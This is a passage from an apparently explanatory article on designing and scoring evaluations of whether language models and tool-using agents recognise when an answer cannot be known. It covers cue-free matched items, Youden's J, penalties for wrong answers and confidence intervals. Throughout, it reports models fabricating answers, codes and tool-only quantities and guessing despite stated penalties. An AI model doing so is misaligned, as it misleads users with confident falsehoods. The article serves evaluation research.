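A perfect subject scores +100. A subject that declines equally often in both cases scores 0, and one that declines more of the answerable questions scores below 0. In the Know2Guess results, Qwen3-8B's J is 100 − 36, or +64, and Mistral's is 94 − 4, or +90.

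J doesn't depend on how many questions of each kind the test contains, unlike a score that subtracts the percentage of wrong actions from the percentage of right ones. Aggarwal had planned to use such a score, with a target of +42. On a test with 216 unanswerable and 72 answerable questions, a program that always declines is right 75% of the time and wrong 25%, so it scores +50, which is above the target.

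J does not measure whether the answers are correct, so accuracy on the answerable questions needs its own baseline. In the share experiment, the right answer to 29 of the 40 answerable questions was "no", so a program that always answers "no" would score 72.5%.

### A one-word rule with a perfect score

J detects a subject that always declines, but not one that relies on wording. Aggarwal calculated what several degenerate strategies would score on the transfer sets. The table adds scores for random declining and for the best of the 12 models.

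| Strategy | Declines unanswerable questions | Declines answerable questions | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always decline | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Always answer | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Decline half of the questions at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Decline if the question contains "will" | 100% | 0% | +100 |
| Grok 4.3, with the most evidence | 87.5% | 0% | +88 |

The word "will" appears in every unanswerable question and in none of the answerable ones, so a program that searches for it outscores every model. The phrase "According to the data shown" predicts that a question is answerable. Aggarwal had checked that no single word predicted the right answer, but had not checked whether any word predicted that an answer existed.

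This flaw can't explain why commitment rose with the amount of evidence, because the forecasts contained "will" at every level. But it does make it unclear why some models declined. The transfer sets can't show whether Grok 4.3 declined because the answers were unknowable or because it tends to decline questions about the future.

### Balancing the tense

The doubt was most serious for a small model, with 3 billion parameters, that Aggarwal had trained to decline unknowable questions. Its 540 training examples were mostly about dice, coins, jars, timers and calendars. After training, it did not commit to an answer on any of the 40 share questions, at any level of evidence. But a model trained on random future events might simply learn to decline any question about the future.

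Aggarwal therefore tested it on 240 new questions that separate tense from knowability:

| | Present tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|
| **Answerable** | 72 | 48, such as whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now will ring before the hour |
| **Unanswerable** | 54, such as whether a die that somebody has rolled and covered shows at least 6 | 66 |

The 48 answerable questions about the future and the 54 unanswerable ones about the present test whether a subject is relying on tense, because a subject that declines everything about the future would get all 102 wrong. Over the whole set, it would decline 66 of the 120 unanswerable questions (55%) and 48 of the 120 answerable ones (40%), for a J of +15. Calculating J separately for each tense removes this small advantage, giving 0 for both.

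The trained model declined all 54 unanswerable questions about the present and none of the 48 answerable ones about the future. Its J was +97 within the present tense and +100 within the future tense, and a second, independently trained model got the same scores. This is strong evidence against the tense rule. The result depends mainly on epistemic questions, which make up 39 of the 54. The other 15 are aleatoric, which is a small sample.

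The unanswerable questions also often contain "fair", "hidden" or "covered", and a subject might decline whenever it sees these words. Aggarwal replies that the panels in the transfer sets contain no such words and the model still declines there. But in those sets the word "will" reveals the condition. Each set therefore rules out only one of the two cues, and a subject that had learned both might pass both sets. A better test would contain neither cue. For example, it could ask about a covered playing card without mentioning chance or concealment, and pair that question with one about a card whose value the text states.

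### Where these results are weak

The trained model's success also depends on the response format. When the prompt offered a web search and left no room for reasoning, the model declined only 20–28% of the unanswerable questions about the present, and its J within that tense fell to +18 or +19. On the transfer sets, one training run scored 0 in all three domains with this format. The models trained on the 540 examples usually asked for a search instead of committing, which is wrong but less harmful. One model trained on a slightly smaller set did worse, committing to a probability on all 48 cryptocurrency and weather questions at the highest level of evidence.

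Accuracy on answerable questions also fell, from 89–99% to 46–78%, which suggests that the format was hurting the model's reasoning in general. Aggarwal can't fully separate the effects of format and questions, because both changed at once in some comparisons. An evaluator should therefore try a matched test in more than one format before concluding that a subject can or can't judge knowability.

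The weather questions are the least convincing. The panel includes a probability of rain from real forecasting models, which have some skill ten days ahead. If the panel gives 24% and the tested model answers 24%, the tested model may be using the evidence correctly, but the scoring counts that answer as a mistake. The sports and weather sets also have no recorded outcomes, so Aggarwal couldn't check whether the questions were as unpredictable as intended.

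The study is a single-author preprint, and most of the increase with a full panel comes from one company's models. But the raw outputs are public, so others can recalculate the results.

### Pairs that differ by one edit

A more direct way to prevent such cues is to start with an answerable item and change only what makes it answerable. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 263 pairs of agent tasks this way. The two tasks in a pair differ by a single change to the request, the environment or a tool. In one unanswerable task, a file's own data gives its version as 2024, while an official register gives 2025.

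A model earns credit for a pair only if it acts on the first task and abstains on the second, so always acting and always refusing both score zero. A model that acts at random with probability *p* gets both right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%. The best of 17 models scored 59.5%. In 97 of the pairs, the model can discover the problem only by using its tools, so the wording of the request shouldn't reveal it.

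Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, apply the same idea to 53 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad. They delete one example from each puzzle and leave the questions unchanged. In a puzzle about Pali, an ancient Indian language, only one line contains "hoti", the word for "is":

| Pali | English |
|---|---|
| mahāmatto nisīdati | The minister sits down. |
| samano tathāgato hoti | The philosopher is enlightened. |
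| samane attham pucchanti | They ask the philosophers the meaning. |

Without the second line, the solver can no longer find the word needed to translate "The meaning of the world is god" into Pali. The question looks the same, so a subject can't detect the change from its wording.

For each example, a program counts the questions whose text or answer contains a word found in no other example. It then deletes the example with the highest count. By this criterion, 46 of the puzzles have at least one example that some question needs. In the other seven, no single deletion removes a needed word.

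The criterion is only approximate, because the program treats each word as indivisible. For example, the Pali line is also the only one shown here with "samano", the subject form of "philosopher", but a solver can reconstruct it from "samane" and the "-o" ending of "mahāmatto". The direction of translation matters too, because a solver may guess from the rest of the sentence that "hoti" means "is", but needs the missing example or some knowledge of Pali to produce "hoti" from "is".

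Three models compared the shortened puzzles with the originals and judged between 23 and 33 of the 46 supposedly damaged puzzles unsolvable. Majmudar and Filatova use these judgements only as a cross-check, but the disagreement is a good reason to inspect each deletion by hand.

The original puzzles also serve as a baseline for abstention. Majmudar and Filatova told the models to write "N/A" when the context was insufficient. Each model received 106 shortened puzzles, half with a targeted deletion and half with a random one. This table counts puzzles on which the model abstained or gave no output:

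| Model | Shortened puzzles | Of these, puzzles it had answered in the original version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 21 |

Claude's 30 abstentions are weak evidence that it often noticed missing information. In nine of those cases, it had also abstained on the original version. Of the other 21, ten followed random deletions and 11 followed targeted ones. If Claude had been responding to the missing word, it should have abstained more often after targeted deletions, since random ones often remove nothing essential.

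Correct answers after a deletion are harder to interpret. Gemini's score on a Cherokee puzzle rose from 0.70 to 0.90 after the deletion of an example that Gemini had judged essential. The puzzles are public, so the model may have recalled the answers. Chance could also have raised the score, because each model attempted each version only once and a deletion usually leaves most of a puzzle's questions intact, so results on those questions can vary between runs. An evaluator should run each version several times and score the damaged questions separately.

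### Sets that differ in subject matter

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* uses a much looser design. Of its 100 answerable questions, 80 cover geography, science, history and mathematics, and 20 cover true but surprising facts, such as Venus having a day longer than its year. The 100 unanswerable questions fall into four groups of 25: fictional people and papers; fictional historical events; invented citations; and future, private or impossible matters.

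The surprising facts are useful because they prevent a subject from succeeding by declining whatever sounds odd. But the study does not report matching the questions' wording. Two groups of questions, one about citations and the other about future, private and impossible matters, have no counterpart among the answerable categories. A rule that declines only those two groups would therefore reach a J of about +50 without judging the other 150 questions.

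The same difference in topic complicates the study's main measurement. The study uses a model's uncertainty in choosing each token to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, and this measure ranks a pair correctly about 76% of the time. Uncertainty on the same questions correlates strongly across the four main models (0.76), and the study concludes that properties of the question drive the signal. Those properties could include the topic. The researchers balanced the length of the responses and compared the measure with other response features, but a classifier given only the questions would be a more relevant baseline.

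*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) describes this problem for tests of whether a model knows what it knows. Suppose a model is good at science and poor at history. A predictor that expects wrong answers to all history questions will often be right, though it has learned nothing about whether the model knows any particular fact. Question type can mislead in the same way, because guesses on yes-or-no questions are often right.

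They also criticize SelfAware, a dataset that labels questions such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?" as unanswerable. The label is the same no matter how much the subject knows about mountains, and the subject can sort such questions by reading comprehension, without knowing its own limits.

Seo and colleagues propose estimating how well the question alone predicts errors and subtracting that from the full score. In an invented example, if a predictor with access to the model's state ranks 80% of pairs correctly and one based only on the question ranks 72%, at most 8 points would count as self-knowledge. The subtraction assumes that the two sources of information add up. If a model has real self-knowledge about its limits in history, the question-only predictor may get many of the same cases right, and the subtraction will understate that self-knowledge. This method is useful for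 an existing dataset, but matching the questions in advance gives a clearer result.

### Using the same words in both conditions

An evaluator can also use each text and each question in both conditions. Suppose that in one text, Orla Venn works at the Tarrow mill in Quillby and Pim Dace walks past the Sorrel mill in Dunmere every morning. A second text is identical except that the two people's names are swapped.

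| | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| In which town does Orla Venn work? | Quillby | Cannot be known |
| In which town does Pim Dace work? | Cannot be known | Quillby |

Both texts contain the same words, and each question is worded the same way in both of its uses. A subject that decides from the text alone or the question alone will have a J of 0. To score +100, it has to connect the person in the question with the right sentence.

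It could still do this with a narrow rule, such as looking for "works at" after the name. The evaluator can make that rule fail by varying the verbs or stating the workplace indirectly. Tests that use only the text or only the question would miss the rule, just as they would miss Feng and colleagues' code words.

### A checklist before testing

1. Make one edit per pair. If the edit deletes a fact, put an irrelevant sentence of similar length in its place, so that the prompt doesn't become shorter. Add a third version that loses a redundant fact instead, to show how the subject reacts to deletion itself.
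2. Balance tense, topic, question type and typical words between the conditions. If the unanswerable questions mention dice or the future, some of the answerable ones should too.
3. Train a classifier that sees only the question, then another that sees only the context. Keep both members of a pair together when dividing the items into training and test data. Otherwise, the classifier may learn the label of one member, apply it to its twin and score below chance, which would hide a real cue. With 120 items of each kind, a useless classifier will usually rank between 43% and 57% of the pairs correctly.
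4. Calculate the score of each degenerate strategy on the finished set, using the same measure as for the subject. Include always declining, always answering, and declining whenever a particular word appears. A program can try every word in the set. Because the best of many words will look good by luck, the evaluator should repeat the search with shuffled labels and compare the results.

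## Scoring the answers and reading the pattern across conditions

Very different subjects can get the same overall percentage when an evaluator adds up the right responses across the four matched conditions. Suppose a test has 100 items per condition and counts abstaining as right in the absent condition. One subject computes many answers but usually makes one up when it lacks the facts. It gets 98 copied, 62 derived and 27 guessable items right and abstains on 29 of the absent ones, for a total of 216 out of 400. Another subject computes few answers and makes up none. It gets 98 copied and 18 derived items right and declines everything else, so its total is also 216 (98 + 18 + 0 + 100).

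A total for a single condition can mislead too. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) includes a test of 100 TruthfulQA questions, all without the evidence needed to answer them, so accuracy on it is the abstention rate.

### Sorting the responses

In each condition, the evaluator should count correct answers, wrong answers, abstentions and hedged answers separately. A hedged answer is one the subject marks as doubtful, as in "perhaps 4271". Blank, garbled and cut-off replies need their own count, because they don't show that the subject chose to abstain.

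Whether a hedge is appropriate depends on the condition. It is needless when the note states the code, but acceptable in the guessable condition. In the absent condition, "perhaps 4271" wrongly implies that there is some reason to favour 4271. The evaluator should decide how to score hedges before the test. Afterwards, the evaluator should recount the results with every hedge as an answer, and again with every hedge as an abstention, to check whether the conclusion depends on that decision.

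Wrong answers in the derived condition also need splitting into those copied from the text and the rest.

The coding method can change the results considerably. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, asked small open models short factual questions. A language model judged each whole reply, while a simple program looked for an abstention phrase in the first sentence. With the standard prompt, 12.7% of the replies were abstentions declared in the first sentence, and the judge found another 7.7% that declined in some other way. In three of the four model families, nearly all abstentions were of this second kind, so the program missed them. On a random sample of 240 replies, the judge agreed with carefully checked labels 97.1% of the time and the program 83.8%.

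### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Copied | Derived | Guessable | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure copying | Mostly correct | Wrong, often repeating part of the text | At the floor | Fabrications taken from the text |
| Computing | Mostly correct | Often correct, less so with more steps | At the floor | No prediction |
| Guessing from priors | Near the floor | Near the floor | At the floor, which is higher if some answers are likelier | Fabrications that favour popular values |
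| Recall | Correct on known facts | Correct on known items, wrong on new ones | Above the floor on known items | Correct on known items, wrong on newly drawn values |
| Leakage | Correct | Correct, however many steps | Far above the floor | Gives the sealed answers |
| Blanket refusal | Abstains | Abstains | Abstains | Abstains |
| Judging knowability correctly | Answers | Answers | Abstains or marks a guess | Abstains |

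The copied column separates few of these explanations. The derived column shows whether a model is computing answers or only copying them, and the last two columns reveal recall and leakage. A model that refuses everything differs clearly from one with good judgement only in the copied and derived columns.

More than one row can be true of the same subject. For example, a subject that can compute an answer may still fail to notice that a needed fact is missing.

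### An invented example with 100 items per condition

The table below gives the full results for the first subject, using invented figures throughout. The derived items are sums like the one for the locker, each guessable item has four equally likely answers, and the absent items ask for random four-digit codes.

| Response | Copied | Derived | Guessable | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 98 | 62 | 27 | 0 |
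| Wrong | 2 | 33 | 73 | 71 |
| Abstained | 0 | 5 | 0 | 29 |
| Hedged | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

**Guessable.** A subject that only guesses will get 25 of the 100 items right on average. The standard error, which measures how much a score typically varies by luck, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for a success rate *p* on *n* independent items. Here it is √(0.25 × 0.75/100), or 4.3 percentage points. The score of 27 is less than half a standard error above 25, and a subject that only guesses would score 27 or higher about 36% of the time.

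The result is consistent with guessing but doesn't prove it. The 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either side of the observed score) runs from about 18% to 36%. At the upper end, the corrected score would be about one in seven, so the subject could still know some of the answers.

**Derived.** If the numbers are new, copying, guessing and recall would almost never give the right sum, so the 62 correct answers are evidence that the subject can add numbers in this format. The 95% interval for its accuracy is 52% to 72%. Since the subject read nearly all the copied items correctly, most of its failures probably come from adding the numbers. The score does not show which method of addition the subject used, or whether it could handle longer numbers.

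This reading depends on having ruled out copying. If an old log had also contained the sum for 60 of the items, a subject that could only copy would have found about 59 of them, and a score of 62 would be poor evidence of addition.

On the **absent** items, the subject made up a code 71 times, so it often fails to recognize that it lacks the answer. It can tell to some extent, because it abstained on 29 of these items and only five derived ones, for a Youden's J of +24. It never gave a sealed code, so there is no sign of a leak. The best explanation of the whole pattern is that the subject can read, can often add, and usually fabricates an answer when the facts are missing.

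### What zero fabrications would show

If the subject had abstained on all 100 absent items, its true fabrication rate could still be about 3%. A subject that fabricates 3% of the time has a 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 4.8%, chance of completing 100 independent items without fabricating. In general, when a subject fabricates on none of *n* items, the 95% upper bound *p* on its fabrication rate solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and is roughly 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below 1%, an evaluator therefore needs about 300 items with no fabrications.

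Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error beside every score. But when there are no fabrications in 100 items, the usual formula gives √(0 × 1/100), or zero, which wrongly implies that the result is certain. The formula is also unreliable for scores near 100%. For the score of 98 out of 100 on the copied items, an exact binomial calculation gives a 95% interval of 93.0% to 99.8%.

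### Comparing matched items

Matched items let the evaluator compare two versions of the same question, so the result depends much less on which questions were chosen. Suppose the notes in the 100 derived items also mention last week's code, and the evaluator suspects that this distracts the subject. The evaluator deletes the old code from every note, and the score rises from 62 to 70 (again, invented figures).

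| | Right without the old code | Wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with the old code** | 60 | 2 |
| **Wrong with it** | 10 | 28 |

If the evaluator treats the two scores as unrelated, the standard error of the difference is √(4.9² + 4.6²), or 6.7 points. The 95% interval for the 8-point gain is then −5 to +21, which is inconclusive. In a paired analysis, the evaluator instead calculates the change on each item and takes the standard error of their mean, which is 3.4 points. This gives an interval of about +1 to +15.

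The exact version of McNemar's test uses only the 12 items whose result changed. If the old code made no difference, each of these items would be equally likely to change in either direction. A split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would then occur 3.9% of the time, so the result is fairly good evidence that the old code was a distraction.

Miller recommends the same method for comparing two models on one set of questions. The gain in precision is largest when the models get the same questions wrong.

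### Resampling families of items

These calculations assume that the items are independent, but a model that gets one item right tends to get others from the same template right too. Miller measured the effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for questions that share a passage roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

If the 100 derived items come from 20 templates with five items each, and a subject always passes or fails a whole template, the test contains only 20 independent observations. The standard error of the 62% score is then 10.9 points instead of 4.9. Similarly, if a subject fabricates no answers on 100 absent items from 20 such templates, its true fabrication rate could plausibly be as high as 14%.

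Real items usually fall between full independence and full dependence, and a bootstrap can estimate the uncertainty without assuming either. A program draws 20 templates at random with replacement from the original 20, includes every item and condition for each template drawn, and recalculates the scores. It repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the scores forms the interval. Drawing individual rows would break up the families and make the interval too narrow. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, resamples whole clusters for this reason. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases, and cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

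Repeated runs of the same item also form a family, so five runs on 100 items don't amount to 500 independent observations. The evaluator should average the runs on each item first. In an example by Miller where difficulty varies evenly across the questions, using two runs instead of one cuts the variance of the score by a third, and using four cuts it by half. Unlimited runs would cut it by only two thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions.

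With many subjects, some differences will appear by chance. Ten subjects make 45 pairs, and at the 5% level about two pairs will differ significantly even if all ten are equally good. *evalci* can correct for this across all comparisons, including those the evaluator doesn't plan to report.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. An answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, and abstaining earns zero, so answering never scores worse than abstaining. In the guessable condition above, the subject gained 27 points by guessing and would have gained none by abstaining.

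In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this point to explain why models still state falsehoods confidently. The first part of their argument concerns initial training on text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it has barely seen. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, they expect a newly trained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

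Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but developers choose and adjust models partly by their benchmark scores. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. A model that guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when it is uncertain. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post about the paper, adds that better knowledge won't remove the problem entirely, because some real questions have no available answer.

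Experiments with training rewards support the claim that an incentive to guess causes models to guess, though the incentive's existence alone doesn't prove it. *KARL* (2026) trained models to answer questions with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Accuracy rose, and the models stopped abstaining altogether.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer or an expression of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. The trained model abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure facts, mainly ones it would otherwise have got wrong. Always abstaining would have earned full reward, but the training also penalized large departures from the model's original behaviour. These experiments trained directly on the reward, whereas a public benchmark usually influences a model through its developers' choices.

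### The break-even confidence

A penalty for wrong answers can make abstaining worthwhile. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*. Answering then earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. This is above zero when

*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*)

The right-hand side is the break-even confidence *t*. Solving for the penalty gives *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*), so a subject should answer only above 50% confidence if the penalty is 1, above 75% if it is 3, and above 90% if it is 9. (The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for 75%, which doesn't match its own formula.)

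Here are the invented subject's scores under these penalties. Declining every item would score zero throughout.

| Penalty | Break-even confidence | Copied | Derived | Guessable | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 98 | 62 | 27 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 96 | 29 | −46 | −71 |
| 3 | 75% | 92 | −37 | −192 | −213 |
| 9 | 90% | 80 | −235 | −630 | −639 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, the 71 fabrications don't lower the score. With a penalty of 3, even the score on derived answers falls below zero, the score for declining every question, although the subject can add. A negative score therefore shows that the subject answers too readily for the penalty, but it is weak evidence about whether the subject can do the task.

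The deduction of 1/(*k* − 1) in *STEER-ME* and *MuseBench* deters guessing much less. Its break-even confidence is 1/*k*, the chance that a random guess among *k* options is right. A blind guess therefore scores zero on average, but a subject that can rule out even one option gains by guessing.

### Objections and later tests

A subject can't adapt to a penalty it hasn't been told about, and it may have its own confidence threshold for answering. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model with no instructions about when to answer answered about half the time when its confidence was 67.5%. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the threshold and the penalty in the questions of established benchmarks instead of creating more specialized tests of hallucination.

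They acknowledge that sorting responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" ignores hedging and treats a trivial mistake like a dangerous one. They also acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a model that obeys one in a test may not behave the same way in ordinary use. InfoQ's *OpenAI Study Investigates the Causes of LLM Hallucinations and Potential Solutions* (2025) notes a more basic disagreement over what counts as a hallucination. That disagreement matters less for absent items, where it is clear what counts as a fabrication.

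Another objection is that models may ignore the stated rule. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested four frontier models on 4,326 factual questions. They also tried a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Each cell shows the average score without the safeguard, then with it.

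| Model | No penalty, rule unstated | Penalty of 1, rule unstated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard lowers every score when errors carry no penalty and raises every score when they lose a point, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have a reason not to use it. With the penalty, the safeguard raises scores whether or not the model is told the rule. Stating the rule mainly helps the models without the safeguard, which suggests that they adapt to it. These models also abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but all four still answered too often and scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9.

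Other models hardly adapted. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), 11 models answered 1,273 medical questions under several stated penalties and never abstained. On GPQA's harder science questions, some models did adapt, but GPT-4o abstained on only about 21% even when the penalty for an error was 100 points, where answering calls for 99% confidence. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) also found that models kept answering as the penalty rose. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer didn't help, but their scores could improve when a program applied the right threshold to their reported confidence.

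Moon shows that even a large rise in abstention may be unrelated to the threshold. The main test covered 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by −0.8 points. Without it, the higher threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 points, the opposite of what the rule requires. Eight other models, with up to 32 billion parameters, also barely responded to the threshold with the extra line.

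An evaluator can also check individual items. If a subject's beliefs stay the same, it should never decline a question at a 50% threshold and answer it at 90%. With the standard prompt, Moon's models broke this rule on 13.5% of items on average, and one did so on 40%. Random variation in the replies or a change in belief caused by the prompt could explain some of these reversals.

### I-CALM

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a prompt that combines stated payoffs with a request for the model's confidence and five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0.4. If *p* is the probability that the model's answer is correct, answering earns 2*p* − 1 points on average, which is more than the 0.4 for abstaining only when *p* is above 0.70.

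After each abstention, the researchers asked the model for its best guess, so they could count how many wrong answers and how many right answers it had withheld. Their measure is a version of J, the share of would-be wrong answers that the model withheld minus the share of would-be right answers that it withheld.

These are results on PopQA for three prompts. The last column follows from the other figures and the payoffs.

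| Model and prompt | Answered | Wrong among answers | J | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, plain question | 97.0% | 53.3% | +4 | −0.05 |
| GPT-5 mini, told to admit uncertainty | 29.0% | 22.0% | +35 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5 mini, I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | +44 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, plain question | 99.9% | 44.4% | 0 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, told to admit uncertainty | 70.4% | 32.5% | +31 | 0.36 |
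| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, I-CALM | 70.6% | 32.2% | +38 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 8B, plain question | 96.3% | 68.3% | +5 | −0.34 |
| Llama 3 8B, told to admit uncertainty | 0.2% | 12.1% | +1 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3 8B, I-CALM | 44.7% | 51.5% | +49 | 0.21 |

All three models have their highest J with I-CALM, so their abstentions fall more often on questions they would get wrong. But a program that always declined would earn 0.40 per question, more than any of the models earned with I-CALM. Well-calibrated models that followed the payoffs would be right on more than 70% of the questions they answered, but none of the three reached that level.

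Zong and colleagues also compared I-CALM with a simpler method that answers the same number of questions but chooses those with the highest reported confidence. They report an average improvement in J of 28.7%. The average combines a 78% gain for Llama, a 16% gain for Gemini and an 8% loss for GPT-5 mini, so it depends heavily on Llama, the weakest model.

The payoffs affect behaviour. When Zong and colleagues removed them from GPT-5 mini's prompt, the share of questions it answered rose from 56% to 76% and J fell from +44 to +33. But the model didn't maximize its expected score. Raising the penalty for an error from 1 to 100 moves the break-even confidence from 70% to above 99%, yet the model abstained on 47% of the questions it would have got wrong, compared with 48% before. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 points makes abstaining the better choice on every question, but the model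 still answered 68% of those it would have got right. It responded much more to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for errors.

Every question in these tests has a known answer, so the results don't show whether I-CALM would stop a model from inventing a locker code. The forced second guess is still useful on a ladder. In the derived condition, it shows whether a subject that abstained could have computed the answer. In the absent condition, frequent matches between the guesses and the sealed answers would reveal a leak that the abstentions had hidden, though a guess made on request isn't a fabrication.

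## Applying the conditions to agents that use tools

A single chain of tool calls can put an agent in all four conditions. Suppose a customer of an online shop asks what order 58213 costs with delivery, whether it has shipped, and how much is left on a gift card. The agent calls one tool to look up the order and another for the card. The first return lists three lamps at £46.50 each and a delivery fee of £7.80, but leaves out the order's status. The second return has the code "ok", which normally means the call succeeded, but has "[REDACTED]" in place of the balance.

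| Value | What the agent has | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Order number, 58213 | The customer's message states it | Copied |
| Total, £147.30 | The first return gives the prices and the fee | Derived |
| Status of the order | The tool's description lists four words: pending, packed, shipped, delivered | Guessable |
| Balance of the gift card | The second return contains only a placeholder | Absent |

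The agent should pass on the order number, calculate the total, and report that the status and the balance are missing.

Tools make the guessable and absent conditions harder to build because an agent can use them to search for the missing answer. The balance is absent only if no tool, file or repeated call that the agent can use reveals it, so the evaluator has to check every tool the agent has, including those the task doesn't need. The status is a one-in-four guess only if the evaluator picked it at random from the four words, with each equally likely.

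Mistakes also carry over from one step to the next. An agent that miscopies the order number may receive somebody else's order and add up the prices correctly. The evaluator should check the total against the order the agent received, and count the wrong order number as a separate copying error.

### Recording where each value came from

To sort an agent's values into conditions, an evaluator needs a record of where each value came from. *SAP* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses such a record to build training conversations for agents. It gives every argument (a value that an agent passes to a tool) one of five tags.

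| Tag | Where the value comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | The environment as it stood before the conversation | An address stored in the customer's account |
| Earlier output | A tool's return at an earlier turn | A card number from an account lookup |
| Earlier user message | The user's words at an earlier turn | An order number from two messages ago |
| Newly created | The user's words at this turn | An order number in the latest message |
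| Fallback | A replacement for a planned source that proved unusable | A stored user ID, after a search for the recipient found nothing |

A language model plans the tool calls and declares a source for each argument. A second model fills in the values, and a program immediately runs each call to check that it works. Another model writes the messages last, so that they match what the tools returned. In one case, the agent had to copy `routes.js`, a file whose name came from an earlier directory listing. Without the check at each turn, the model wrote `route.js`, and both the copy and the next command failed.

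Tian and colleagues also count how many turns pass from a value's first appearance to its use. A value that appears at turn 1 and is used as an argument at turn 3 has a chain length of two. An evaluator can vary this length to test whether an agent still copies correctly when the source is further back.

Long chains don't reliably arise by themselves. When Tian and colleagues removed the tags but kept the rest of the planning, none of the arguments came from an earlier tool's output. A small model trained on data made without declared sources scored 24.0% on a test of multi-turn tool use, compared with 30.4% for the same model trained on the tagged data. An evaluator who writes multi-turn tasks without tracking sources may likewise produce few that depend on earlier results.

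The tags record where a value comes from but not what the agent has to do with it. The price of a lamp and the total of the order both come from a tool's return, but the agent copies the price and computes the total. The evaluator should add a second label for the operation, such as copying, reformatting or calculating.

*ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to find tasks that an agent can't complete without the earlier tool's output. It sorts pairs of tools from a library of 50,011 by whether one tool needs the other's result. In a value dependency, the later tool has a required argument that the agent can get only from the earlier tool's output. For example, a tool that looks up a cocktail recipe by its ID depends on the tool that lists the cocktails with their IDs. A search for nearby places depends on a tool that converts an address into coordinates, unless the user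 has given the coordinates. Two weather tools that both take the user's coordinates don't depend on each other.

A value dependency makes it easy to build matched conditions. If the earlier return includes the cocktail's ID, the argument is copied. If the evaluator deletes the ID, the argument becomes absent, provided that IDs are hard to guess and the agent hasn't memorized them. Three language models voted on each pair of tools and a fourth broke ties, so the dependency labels may contain errors. If an agent still supplies the right ID after the deletion, it got the ID another way, and the dependency isn't real for that agent.

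### Values that only a tool can supply

A program can search the record for values that have no source. Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) did this in *PEN-STACK* for agents that help design gene insertions into the human genome. They wrote 40 design goals, each requiring six quantities that only a computation can provide, such as the expected number of off-target sites. They counted a quantity as fabricated if the model stated it as fact and no tool call had produced it.

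Without tools or any warning, models from three families fabricated between 97.1% and 100% of the 240 quantities. A prompt that warned against fabrication reduced the count to zero for two of the models and to five for the smallest, which has 1.5 billion parameters. With tools, none of the three fabricated anything, so their fabrication scores were equal. But the two larger models obtained 81% and 84% of the quantities through a tool call, while the smallest obtained only 27% and left most of the work undone.

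These tools return an explicit marker when a request falls outside their scope, so a model can easily recognize that a value is missing. The gift-card tool instead returns the usual success code.

### Fabrication after a tool fails

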